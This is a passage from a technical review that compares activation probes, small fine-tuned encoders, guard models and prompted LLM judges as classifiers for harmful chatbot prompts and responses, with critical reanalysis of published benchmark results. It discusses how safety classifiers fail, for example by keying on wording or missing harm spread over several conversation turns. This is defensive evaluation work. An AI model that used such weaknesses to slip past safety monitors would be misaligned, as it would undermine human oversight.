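The balance between precision and recall fits the same explanation. Qwen3Guard-0.6B caught 95% of the harmful texts in SafeRLHF but only 63% of those in Aegis. Llama Guard 3 1B had 90% precision on BeaverTails but only 54% recall. SIREN's precision and recall were close to each other on every benchmark. Any classifier trained on all seven datasets would tend to flag about the right share of each, because the texts differ in length, style and format, and a nonlinear network can learn a different threshold for each kind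 of text. Jiao and colleagues instead take SIREN's balance as a sign that general language models contain a consistent concept of harm, which safety fine-tuning may distort, but the same pattern would appear even if the backbone had no such concept.

Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the guard models' own hidden states, which helps show how much the labels matter. This raised the average for Qwen3Guard-4B from 83.4 to 87.6, and for Llama Guard 3 8B from 77.0 to 87.1. The guard models had not changed, so their hidden states must already have contained the information needed for these scores. Llama Guard's poor results therefore seem to come mostly from how it turns that information into a verdict under its own policy.

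On the general backbones, SIREN scored 86.7 and 86.3, within a point of those figures, so safety fine-tuning of the backbone adds very little once a probe has the benchmark's labels. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of reading every layer. That would require fine-tuning the guard models on the same 236,528 texts and comparing again.

### Think, a benchmark SIREN had not seen

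A fairer test uses text from a source that SIREN never trained on. The Qwen team built the Think benchmark by giving harmful prompts to three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. People then labelled this reasoning as safe or unsafe. Because every prompt is harmful, a classifier can't do well just by recognising dangerous prompts.

Jiao and colleagues report that SIREN beat the guard models on the reasoning of all three models. At the eight-billion-parameter size, it led Llama Guard 3 by an average of 11.2 F1 points. Llama Guard 3 1B did no better than chance. The researchers plot the comparison with Qwen3Guard but don't give the scores, so the size of that lead is hard to judge.

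SIREN led Llama Guard 3 8B by 9.3 points on the seven familiar benchmarks, and by more on Think. If the lead had come only from training on the benchmarks' own data, it should have shrunk on Think. So SIREN has some advantage, at least over Llama Guard, that carries over to new text. Part of that advantage may come from a weakness of Llama Guard, whose makers designed it for ordinary prompts and responses. Written reasoning often discusses a dangerous request at length before refusing it, and a guard model not trained on such text could easily misjudge it.

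The team also tested SIREN on unfinished reasoning, against the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. SIREN had caught more of the harmful examples by the end of the passage that annotators had marked as unsafe, and at several points up to 256 tokens later. But this test used only unsafe examples, so it measures recall and not false alarms. We can't tell from these figures whether SIREN was better at recognizing unsafe reasoning or just flagged more text, safe or unsafe.

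### A probe on the last layer

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) tested a simpler design, closer to a typical embedding-based reward model. They trained a six-layer network on the last token's vector from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They report that the network has 12.6 million parameters, although the layer sizes they list give 13.9 million. They trained a separate network for each of three datasets and compared the results on two of them with scores reported in other papers.

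| Model | BeaverTails (F1) | AEGIS 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam | 89.9 | – |
| MD-Judge | 86.7 | – |
| GPT-4 | 86.1 | – |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.8 | 76.8 |

The probe trails GPT-4 by 3.4 points and WildGuard by 1.7 on BeaverTails, but leads WildGuard by 1.6 on AEGIS 2.0. Khatri and colleagues call it competitive with guard models hundreds of times its size, which is a reasonable description given these figures. But the comparison has several problems.

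- The rivals' scores come from other papers, which may have used different test examples or settings.
- The probe had trained on each benchmark's own training data, and most of the rivals probably had not. BeaverDam is an exception, since the creators of BeaverTails trained it on their dataset, and it beats the probe by 7.2 points.
- It isn't clear what text the BeaverTails probe used. The labels in BeaverTails are for responses, and Khatri and colleagues say so, but their description of the method has only prompts going into Llama.

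The last problem matters most because BeaverTails has many answers to each question, some safe and some unsafe. If the probe used only the questions, its score measures how well one can guess an answer's safety without seeing the answer. That would be an interesting result about the dataset, but not evidence that the probe can rate responses. If the probe also used the answers, 82.7 is a respectable score for a response classifier.

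F1 scores on BeaverTails also look better than they are, because about 55% of the dataset's answers are unsafe. A classifier that flagged every answer would have a precision of 55% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 71. Llama Guard 2 scores barely higher, at 71.8. The probe's 82.7 is about 12 points above this baseline and BeaverDam's 89.9 is about 19 points above it, so the relative gap between them is larger than it is in the raw scores.

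In the AEGIS 2.0 comparison, the probe and its rivals clearly all rated prompts, so the probe's score of 83.5 does not directly measure how well it rates responses. The third result, an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, is also for prompts, and it covers only the plain ones, about 100,000 of the dataset's 261,000. Khatri and colleagues left out the adversarial prompts, in which the user disguises a harmful request, and the harmless prompts written to resemble them. The 99.1 therefore mostly shows that plainly worded harmful requests are easy to recognise. Leaving out the adversarial prompts is odd, because the paper's stated concern is attackers who disguise what they want.

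### Probes against prompted judges on new data

The most careful comparison with prompted language models is on a related task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a chatbot's output could have serious real-world consequences. The labels describe the whole situation, not the harmfulness of the prompt or the quality of the response, so an entirely innocent question about chest pain counts as high-stakes. The accuracies therefore don't transfer to safety ratings, but the comparison between methods is still informative because it is much fairer than the others.

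#### Setup

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short texts, some high-stakes and some low-stakes. They used these texts to train probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and to fine-tune smaller language models. They also prompted general models and compared the probabilities of two answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. They tested all three methods on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

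The best probe on the development data used attention. It gives each token a concept score, for how strongly the token suggests high stakes, and an attention score, for how much the token should count. The output is the average of the concept scores, weighted according to the attention scores. If two informative tokens have concept scores of 3 and −1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the output is 2.2. With the weights reversed, it is −0.2, which slightly favours low stakes. Each kind of score needs one vector of 8,192 parameters, so the probe has only about 16,000 in total.

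A probe that used only the last token performed consistently badly. Khatri and colleagues also used the last token, so they might have gotten better results with another pooling method, though the best method may differ between tasks.

#### Results

The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted as a judge, had 0.929 in one part of the paper and 0.970 in another, with no explanation for the difference. The probe was therefore behind by either 0.013, which is negligible, or 0.054, which is substantial. The part with the 0.970 figure also includes two larger models that reasoned before answering, DeepSeek V3 at 0.958 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.960.

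It is also unclear whether the probe outperforms the judge on the smaller backbone, Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.887, while the same model prompted as a judge had 0.877 or 0.916.

McKenzie and colleagues describe the probes as comparable to medium-sized language models, either fine-tuned or prompted. This seems fair on average, but results varied between datasets. On Aya Redteaming, a set of hostile prompts, the probes beat every other method except the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. On the mental-health posts, they did worse than nearly every other method, and the researchers don't know why.

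The gap is more serious for a filter that must raise few false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, each method would wrongly flag 990 low-stakes ones. The probe would correctly flag 430 conversations and the language model 550, so most flags from either method would be wrong, and each would miss hundreds of high-stakes conversations.

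These figures probably overstate how well every method would perform on real conversations. The researchers discarded texts that GPT-4o scored in the middle of its scale or with low confidence, and such texts are common in real conversations. GPT-4o also supplied the training texts and the test labels, so the probes and the fine-tuned models could learn its criteria for high stakes, while the prompted models had no such training. Without this advantage, the probe might have been further behind.

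#### A few examples from the right source

McKenzie and colleagues then measured the advantage of training on a benchmark's own data. They took the probe trained on synthetic texts and trained it further on a few labelled examples from each test source, half of them high-stakes. Accuracy improved significantly with 32 examples, and with more, the probe outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic texts still helped when the probe had 256 examples from the source.

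The probe's design, its backbone and the rival judge all stayed the same, so the extra examples alone changed which one did better. This is the clearest evidence that SIREN's lead on its seven benchmarks, and the AEGIS result in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, are partly due to test data that resembles the training data. It is also encouraging for developers who can label a few dozen of their own conversations. But the fine-tuned language models didn't get the same extra examples, and they might have improved as much or more.

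Tillman and Mossing found that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting, which seems to conflict with McKenzie and colleagues' main result. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this is because Tillman and Mossing trained on real data that was closer to their test data and put less effort into their prompts. McKenzie and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions for each judge and chose between them on development data. If a researcher tries only one version and a probe wins, the prompt may just have been poor.

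### Which comparisons are like for like

A fair comparison gives both methods the same texts and the same labels, and neither should have practised on that source unless both have.

| Comparison | What the labels describe | Same test texts for both | Classifier trained on the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM and GPT-4 judges | Pairs of responses | Yes | Not known |
| SIREN and guard models, seven benchmarks | Prompts and responses | Yes | Yes |
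| SIREN and guard models, Think | Written reasoning | Yes | No |
| Khatri and colleagues' probe and published scores | Responses in BeaverTails, prompts in AEGIS 2.0 | Not certain | Yes |
| McKenzie and colleagues' first probe and prompted models | Stakes of a conversation | Yes | No |

Only Think and the first experiment by McKenzie and colleagues meet this standard. In Think, the probe beat guard models. In the McKenzie experiment, the probe did slightly or moderately worse than a large prompted model. These results are compatible because guard models are often weaker judges than large general models. Neither study compares a probe with a strong prompted judge on the safety of ordinary responses.

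Separate studies allow a rough comparison. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled responses to harmful requests as unsafe or not, and a person labelled 185 of them without seeing the model's labels. The two agreed with a kappa of 0.86. Because SIREN flags about as many texts as are really harmful, its kappa is approximately twice its class-averaged F1, minus 1. On Qwen3-4B, this gives SIREN a kappa of about 0.86 on SafeRLHF and 0.69 on BeaverTails.

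The best probe result on responses is about as good as a typical good result for a current LLM judge, and the other probe result is clearly worse. But the probes and judges rated different responses, and kappa depends heavily on how many borderline cases a dataset contains. SIREN had also trained on tens of thousands of examples with labels from the same source, while Claude had only a short set of instructions. The judge would probably do better if both had to rate responses from a new source.

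Helpfulness is even harder to assess, because none of these probes rate it. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which fine-tuned language models consistently predicted people's judgments of chatbot responses better than gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes LightGBM. They don't say whether the boosted trees used embeddings or simpler features such as length. If the trees used embeddings, the result would support the earlier finding that heads do worse than fine-tuned models on helpfulness. Otherwise, it would have little bearing on embedding-based reward models.

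## Do small fine-tuned encoders match LLM-based safety judges?

Small fine-tuned encoders do about as well as many guard models at labelling harmful responses, but the best prompted judges seem to do better. How much better is unclear, because the test labels in the largest comparison don't match its researchers' description of them. Encoders can also rank pairs of responses by preference, and the best recent ones do this better for safety than for ordinary chat.

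### How an encoder differs from a head on frozen embeddings

An encoder classifier also turns a text into a vector and the vector into a score or label, but training changes the encoder's weights, so the vector adapts to the task. The encoder can't reuse the chatbot's hidden states, so it must process every text itself. But it works with any chatbot, including closed ones whose hidden states are unavailable.

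Encoders learn language by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas chatbots learn by predicting the next word. To isolate the effect of this difference, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, built Ettin, a family of encoders and decoders (the type of model behind chatbots) trained in matching sizes on the same data. The encoders were better at classification. One with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder had further training in filling in hidden words.

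Encoders had already done well in a narrow safety application. In *JurEE not Judges*, Nasrabadi (2024) fine-tuned a 184-million-parameter encoder to sort messages to a bank's chatbot into six categories, such as complaints, harmful content and ordinary banking questions. Its F1 was 0.92, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o. But the encoder was trained on about 41,000 examples from the same sources as the test, while GPT-4o received only instructions. Giving the older GPT-3.5 two examples per category raised its F1 from 0.54 to 0.67. The texts were also customers' messages, so the result is weak evidence of how well encoders rate a chatbot's responses.

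### Two Ettin encoders against a panel of judges

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Ettin encoders of 150 and 400 million parameters on the majority votes of their seven-judge panel. They kept all responses to a given question in the same data split, so that an encoder couldn't do well in validation by recognising questions from training.

The final test used 42,899 responses that four chatbots wrote to new prompts from JailbreakBench and AILuminate. Two of the chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written training responses, and the test used the same four types of attack as training. The test is therefore out-of-distribution mainly in its prompts.

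| Evaluator | F1 | Precision | Harmful responses missed | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 0.767 | 74.3% | 20.8% | 5.1% |
| SorryBench judge | 0.706 | 58.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| JailbreakBench judge | 0.615 | 78.1% | 49.3% | 3.1% |
| Ettin, 150 million | 0.547 | 51.9% | 42.2% | 4.8% |
| Ettin, 400 million | 0.449 | 30.4% | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 44.0% | 65.8% | 3.5% |
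| Claude judge | 0.319 | 19.0% | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 23.6% | 55.3% | 9.1% |
| StrongREJECT judge | 0.289 | 17.2% | 10.0% | 25.1% |

The encoders rank in the middle of the panel by F1, but F1 depends heavily on how many responses an evaluator flags. Only about 4.8% of the test responses are labeled harmful, and the Claude judge flags 25.1%. Even if it missed no harmful responses, its precision could be at most 19% and its F1 at most 0.32. Its actual F1 is 0.319, so its low score comes almost entirely from flagging too many responses.

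The threshold also explains most of the F1 gap between the two encoders. They separate harmful from safe responses about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.939 for the smaller and 0.929 for the larger. But the smaller one flags 4.8% of responses, which is about the right number, while the larger one flags 13.4%, which limits its F1 to 0.53. Jeon and colleagues chose both thresholds on validation data, and the smaller encoder's happened to suit the new data better. The larger encoder's threshold may still be preferable for a safety filter, since it misses 15% of harmful responses instead of 42%, though it raises about four times as many false alarms.

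A few of the comparisons don't depend on how one weighs misses against false alarms, because one evaluator is better on both:

- The SorryBench judge has higher precision than either encoder and misses fewer harmful responses.
- The AILuminate judge beats the smaller encoder on both measures.
- The smaller encoder beats Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 on both measures.

The SorryBench result reflects worst on encoders, because that judge runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from 2024. With good instructions, it still beat encoders trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled responses.

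### What do the test labels describe?

All of this assumes that the test labels are right, and it isn't clear what they represent. Jeon and colleagues say they took the labels from the two benchmarks, each label describes the prompt, and nobody labelled the responses, but their results are hard to reconcile with this.

The share of responses labeled harmful equals an evaluator's precision times the share of responses it flags, divided by its recall. For the AILuminate judge, this is 0.743 × 5.1% / 0.792 = 4.8%. The other rows of the table give between 4.3% and 4.8%, or roughly 2,000 of the 42,899 responses. Most of the 1,400 prompts in the two benchmarks are hazardous, so labels for the prompts would mark most examples as harmful. A figure under 5% looks much more like the share of responses that were harmful, since modern chatbots usually refuse hazardous requests.

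Such labels might have come from a majority vote of the seven judges, which is how the researchers labelled their training data. The judges' recalls sum to 4.87, so a response labelled harmful was flagged by an average of 4.87 judges, compared with about 0.6 for the remaining responses. A majority vote would produce this pattern because it requires at least four flags. Careful human labels could produce it too, so this explanation is a guess.

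If the guess is right, the F1 scores measure agreement with the panel, and each judge has an advantage because its own vote helped decide the labels. The encoders did not vote on the test data, but they were trained to imitate the same panel, so their scores would show how well that imitation carries over to new prompts. This is useful to a developer who trusts the panel and wants a cheaper version of it. The scores would not show how often the encoders or the judges agree with people.

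### The high-agreement subset

The ranking is very different on the filtered test data, which leaves out the responses the judges disputed. The Claude judge's F1 rises from 0.319 to 0.999 because the filtering removes its false alarms. The best encoder scores 0.900, behind four of the prompted judges and ahead of the JailbreakBench judge (0.835), Llama Guard 3 (0.752) and Llama Guard 4 (0.499).

This comparison favours the judges, because the encoders can still raise false alarms on the responses that remain. The subset is more informative for comparing encoders with each other. Jeon and colleagues trained some on all the data and others only on responses where the judges largely agreed:

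| Encoder | Training data | F1 | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | Filtered | 0.900 | 90.4% | 89.6% | 0.984 |
| 400 million | Unfiltered | 0.851 | 98.4% | 75.0% | 0.993 |
| 150 million | Filtered | 0.853 | 90.0% | 81.0% | 0.978 |
| 150 million | Unfiltered | 0.800 | 95.6% | 68.8% | 0.988 |

Filtering out 45% of the training data raised F1 by about five points at both sizes, which seems to support the researchers' view that noisy labels limit encoders more than their architecture does. But AUROC fell slightly at both sizes, so the encoders trained on unfiltered data were a little better at ranking harmful responses above safe ones. Their F1 was lower because their thresholds missed too many harmful responses. Adjusting those thresholds might have raised F1 as much as filtering did.

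The encoders score much higher on this subset than on the full test, but that doesn't prove label noise was the problem. The filter removes borderline responses along with mislabelled ones, and any classifier does better without the borderline ones.

### Harm spread over several turns

Both encoders received only the last question and the last response, which is a problem when the harm depends on earlier turns. A response such as "Yes, the second option would work better" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the options were. The paper's appendix shows how often several evaluators missed harmful responses under each type of attack.

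| Type of attack | Ettin, 150 million | Ettin, 400 million | SorryBench judge | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 30.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 61.8% |
| Gradual escalation | 33.2% | 17.6% | 9.0% | 74.8% |
| Misleading context | 39.3% | 18.3% | 8.1% | 63.2% |
| Request spread over turns | 50.6% | 11.6% | 14.8% | 67.1% |

The smaller encoder missed half of the harmful responses when the request was spread over several turns. Jeon and colleagues call this the hardest case for encoders in general, but it was the easiest for the larger encoder. They suggest that larger encoders are better at detecting harm that is spread out. Some of the improvement must come from the larger encoder's looser threshold, which reduced its misses on every type of attack. But a looser threshold alone wouldn't obviously turn the hardest case into the easiest, so size may have helped too. Comparing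 the two encoders at the same false-alarm rate on each type of attack would show whether it did.

The SorryBench judge also missed more of these responses than any other kind, so the difficulty isn't limited to encoders. The true miss rates could be higher for every model. The panel agreed less about these responses than about any others. If the judges whose votes may have set the labels also saw only the final exchange, they would have labelled some harmful responses safe, and models that rated those responses safe would be scored as correct.

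The researchers seem to overstate the problem when they call the lack of context a fundamental limitation of encoders. Weller and colleagues trained the Ettin models on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, which is enough for many whole conversations. A developer could fine-tune the same encoder on the full conversation instead of the last exchange and measure how many of the misses disappear.

### Encoders against guard models

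Guard models and encoders usually differ in training data as well as design, so when one outperforms the other, it is hard to tell why. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) removed the difference in data by fine-tuning LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the same 127,465 examples used to train GuardReasoner. GuardReasoner is a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. LeanGuard has three linear heads on one shared vector, which predict whether the prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the response is harmful.

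LeanGuard's average F1 was 82.9, compared with 82.1 for GuardReasoner 1B and 82.5 for GuardReasoner 3B. The lead is small, but the encoder clearly matched them at a fraction of their size. However, the average weights three tasks equally, so only a third of it concerns harmful responses. On HarmBench responses, LeanGuard scored 81.6, lower than the two GuardReasoners at 84.5 and 85.7.

Na also tested whether the reasoning helped by training the same one-billion-parameter Llama model with and without it. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had the reasoning guard generate its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed for only 5% of inputs. The guard's verdict usually seems to be determined before it generates any reasoning. So LeanGuard matched a guard whose extra computation added little, which is easier than matching a strong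 general model. Harder cases, such as a long policy with many exceptions, might benefit more from reasoning than these benchmarks do.

The encoder had a much larger advantage at a low false-alarm rate. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na took the reasoning guard's score from the probability of the word "harmful" in its verdict. After a page of reasoning, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it barely separates confident mistakes from correct verdicts. An encoder's probabilities are more spread out, so a threshold works better on them.

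LeanGuard also tolerated random label errors well. When Na flipped 30% of its training labels, its F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6. But the errors of LLM judges aren't random, and an encoder trained on their labels can learn them.

#### GLiGuard's scores on responses

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, report scores for responses separately. Their encoder has 300 million parameters and takes the names of the possible labels as part of its input, so one pass can give a safety verdict, a category of harm and whether the chatbot refused. They compared it with much larger guard models:

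| Response benchmark | GLiGuard | Qwen3Guard-8B | WildGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.0 | 87.2 | 86.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.5 | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| BeaverTails | 81.1 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| XSTest | 74.3 | 92.1 | 94.7 |
| Average | 82.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 |

The averages are close only because GLiGuard leads by at least 14 points on SafeRLHF. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard averages 82.1, and the two guard models average 88.6 and 88.5.

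The SafeRLHF comparison may not be fair. Zaratiana and colleagues say they averaged F1 over the harmful and safe classes, but their four scores for WildGuard match those in Na's table, which reports F1 for the harmful class alone. If GLiGuard's scores are class averages and its rivals' are not, the numbers can't be compared. The scoring method could matter a great deal. When Jiao and colleagues tested SIREN, they averaged over both classes and gave Qwen3Guard-4B 89.2 on SafeRLHF, well above GLiGuard's 84.5. Their test examples may also have differed, so the scoring may not explain the gap.

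GLiGuard's clearest weakness is on XSTest, a benchmark in which many prompts sound dangerous but are innocent, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Zaratiana and colleagues found that the part of the model that assigns harm categories sometimes reacts to superficial features of such text, and they list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem for future work.

### Rating the response or the prompt

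A classifier can do fairly well on many safety benchmarks by rating the prompt and ignoring the response, since harmful responses mostly follow harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) measured how much this shortcut can distort a guard model's ratings. The guard is a small decoder (800 million parameters) rather than an encoder, but the shortcut comes from the training data and could affect either.

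One study built pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. After ordinary training on 478,532 responses, the guard judged both responses correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. Flipping a coin for each response would get both right 25% of the time. The guard did worse because it tended to give both responses the same verdict. Its average F1 on six standard response benchmarks was 72.8, which gives little indication of this failure.

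The researchers then trained the guard further on 106,043 responses designed around its mistakes. About half of the unsafe ones start harmlessly and become harmful partway through, whereas 98% of the unsafe responses in the original data were harmful from the first word. Averaging the weights of the old and new versions gave an F1 of 83.6 and 38% fewer false alarms.

None of the encoder studies above reports a test with matched pairs. Jeon and colleagues' training data offers some protection against an encoder learning to ignore the responses. Up to 16 chatbots answered each question, and a question that one chatbot refused often got a harmful answer from another, so an encoder that ignored the responses would get many of these wrong. A matched-pair test is still worth running before using a small classifier on responses, and it needs only a few hundred prompts with one good and one bad response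 each.

### Encoders that rank responses

Labels don't show which of two safe responses is more helpful, so Pan trained encoders on preference pairs. The usual method, putting a head on the encoder's pooled vector, worked poorly. Pan got better results by treating the choice as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, the task encoders originally learned. The input contains an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", both responses, and an unfinished sentence about which choice is better, which the encoder completes with 0 or 1.

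Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, and one model for everything. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, with its two chat categories combined:

| Model | Parameters | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's specialists | 400 million | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Pan's specialists | 150 million | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| Pan's single model | 400 million | 79.2% | 71.0% |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | 400 million | 73.4% | 82.8% |
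| Llama3-SteerLM reward model | 70 billion | 92.8% | 89.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | Not public | 81.6% | 93.0% |

The larger safety specialist scored nearly 8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong judge in 2024, and came within 4 points of a reward model 175 times its size. The chat specialist scored far below both.

Pan acknowledges that her encoders had an advantage over the other reward models. They process both responses together, which makes small differences easier to detect, while the official test has a reward model score each response separately. The comparison with Claude may be fairer, because LLM judges that choose between responses normally process both together as well. The specialists also need prompts that have already been sorted into chat, reasoning and safety. The single model that handled all three scored 10 points lower on safety. Pan tried many combinations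 of settings and doesn't mention separate validation data for choosing among them, so the best results may be slightly inflated.

Because the model needs two responses as input, it can't score a single response and so can't serve as a filter. Choosing the best of 16 responses would take at least 15 comparisons, and an inconsistent model could pick a different winner depending on which responses were compared first. The order of the two responses within the input can also affect the model's choice, as Kirin's withdrawn result showed.

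Whether an encoder is better at judging safety or helpfulness seems to depend more on its training than on its architecture. The chat specialist trained on about 182,000 pairs and the safety specialist on only 42,000, so the shortfall in chat doesn't come from a lack of data. Pan attributes it to the quality of the available pairs and the encoder's lack of prior training on conversation. Training it on ordinary conversations first raised its chat score from 78.8% to 83.9%, which supports the second explanation. OpenAssistant's encoder, by contrast, did better on chat (82.8%) than on safety (73.4%).

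### One reward model used to grade safety and helpfulness

The OpenAssistant model also shows how a small reward model can mislead. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, used it to compare four versions of OPT-350M, a small open language model: the original, one trained to imitate preferred responses (supervised fine-tuning), one trained directly on preference pairs (direct preference optimisation), and one trained both ways. Pant counted a response to a harmful prompt as harmless if it scored −3 or higher, and a response to an ordinary prompt as helpful if it scored above −2.

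| Version of OPT-350M | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 22% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48% | 56% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 36% | 46% |
| Both | 44% | 66% |

The two columns apply different cut-offs to the same score. The reward model learned to predict which response people prefer overall, and it has no separate scale for harm. Pant notes that the original model's responses were sometimes empty or irrelevant, and that these scored very low. Under the −3 rule, an empty response to a request for help with a murder counts as harmful, although it is about as safe as a response can be, and a fluent, dangerous answer could well score higher.

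Pant set the cut-offs by looking at examples. As with any reward model trained only on pairs, a score of −3 has no fixed meaning. The four versions' average scores on the harmful prompts lie between −3.52 and −3.68, close enough to the cut-off that a modest change to it could reclassify many responses. The version with the lowest average score came second for harmlessness.

The sample was also small, with 50 prompts for each quality. The rates of 42% and 48% are 21 and 24 responses, each with a standard error of about 7 points, so the harmlessness results don't show that any version was safer than another. The rise in helpfulness from 22% to 66% is too large to be chance and probably reflects a real improvement in how well the model answers.

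Even when comparing pairs of responses, this reward model picks the wrong one in more than a quarter of RewardBench's safety examples. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) deliberately uses it as a weak reward model, alongside a stronger one with eight billion parameters. Pant chose it partly because its training data included the same Anthropic preferences that supplied the test prompts. That overlap may help it predict which response annotators would prefer, but its score still measures preference, not harm. An encoder trained on safe/unsafe labels would have been a better choice for the first column, since its threshold would at least relate to harm.

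## What happens when the wording or the data source changes?

A probe that labels familiar prompts almost perfectly can miss most of the harmful prompts in a dataset it hasn't seen. Training on many sources helps but doesn't solve the problem, and harmless text that sounds dangerous still causes many false alarms. Nearly all of this evidence is about user prompts. Heads trained on pairs of responses avoid one of the main causes of failure, but hardly anyone has tested how they handle reworded responses.

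### Near-perfect on one source, poor on the next

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's vector from the last layer of seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on at most 500 prompts from one harmless set and at most 500 from one harmful set. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sets.

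The researchers then tried new sources. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test prompts came from two harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and a harmless one, Dolly. These are the shares that some of the probes flagged as harmful:

| Model | Harmful training set | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly (harmless) |
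|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

No probe on any of the seven models flagged more than 30.5% of HarmBench. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, so a looser threshold alone probably wouldn't have fixed those nine. Probes on larger models did no better than probes on smaller ones.

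When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify these prompts, the models labelled at least 96.5% of HarmBench as harmful and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly as harmless. The models had the information needed to tell the prompts apart by the time they answered, but the probes hadn't learned to extract it.

### What had the probes learned?

Wang and colleagues suspected that their probes detected phrasing and alarming words instead of harm. To test this, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short phrases. On familiar data, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and most exceeded 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, were 94% to 98% accurate. Wording alone was therefore almost enough to predict the labels, so a high score on such data is weak evidence that a probe detects harm. These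 results don't prove, however, that the probes relied on the same words as the naive Bayes classifiers.

A more direct test changed the meaning of harmful prompts but kept their form. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy on these "cleaned" prompts was only 8% to 37%. The correct label for a cleaned prompt is harmless, so an accuracy of 8% means the probe wrongly flagged 92% of them as harmful. The paper's wording is easy to misread because it describes a collapse in performance once the harmful content is gone, and one caption refers to high accuracy on the cleaned prompts.

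GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning, and most of the false alarms disappeared. These are the false-alarm rates for probes that used Alpaca as the harmless training set:

| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and rephrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
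| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that the probes relied heavily on sentence form, though the cleaning may have exaggerated the effect. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Language models handle misspellings well, so the hidden states may have kept some of the original meaning.

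The experiment also didn't include rephrased prompts that were still harmful. A probe that detected only AdvBench's phrasing would label any rephrased prompt safe, even a dangerous one, yet it would appear fixed in this table. The poor results on HarmBench suggest that these probes would have missed many harmful rephrased prompts.

Alarming words caused false alarms too. On the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't, the probes flagged 40% to 80%.

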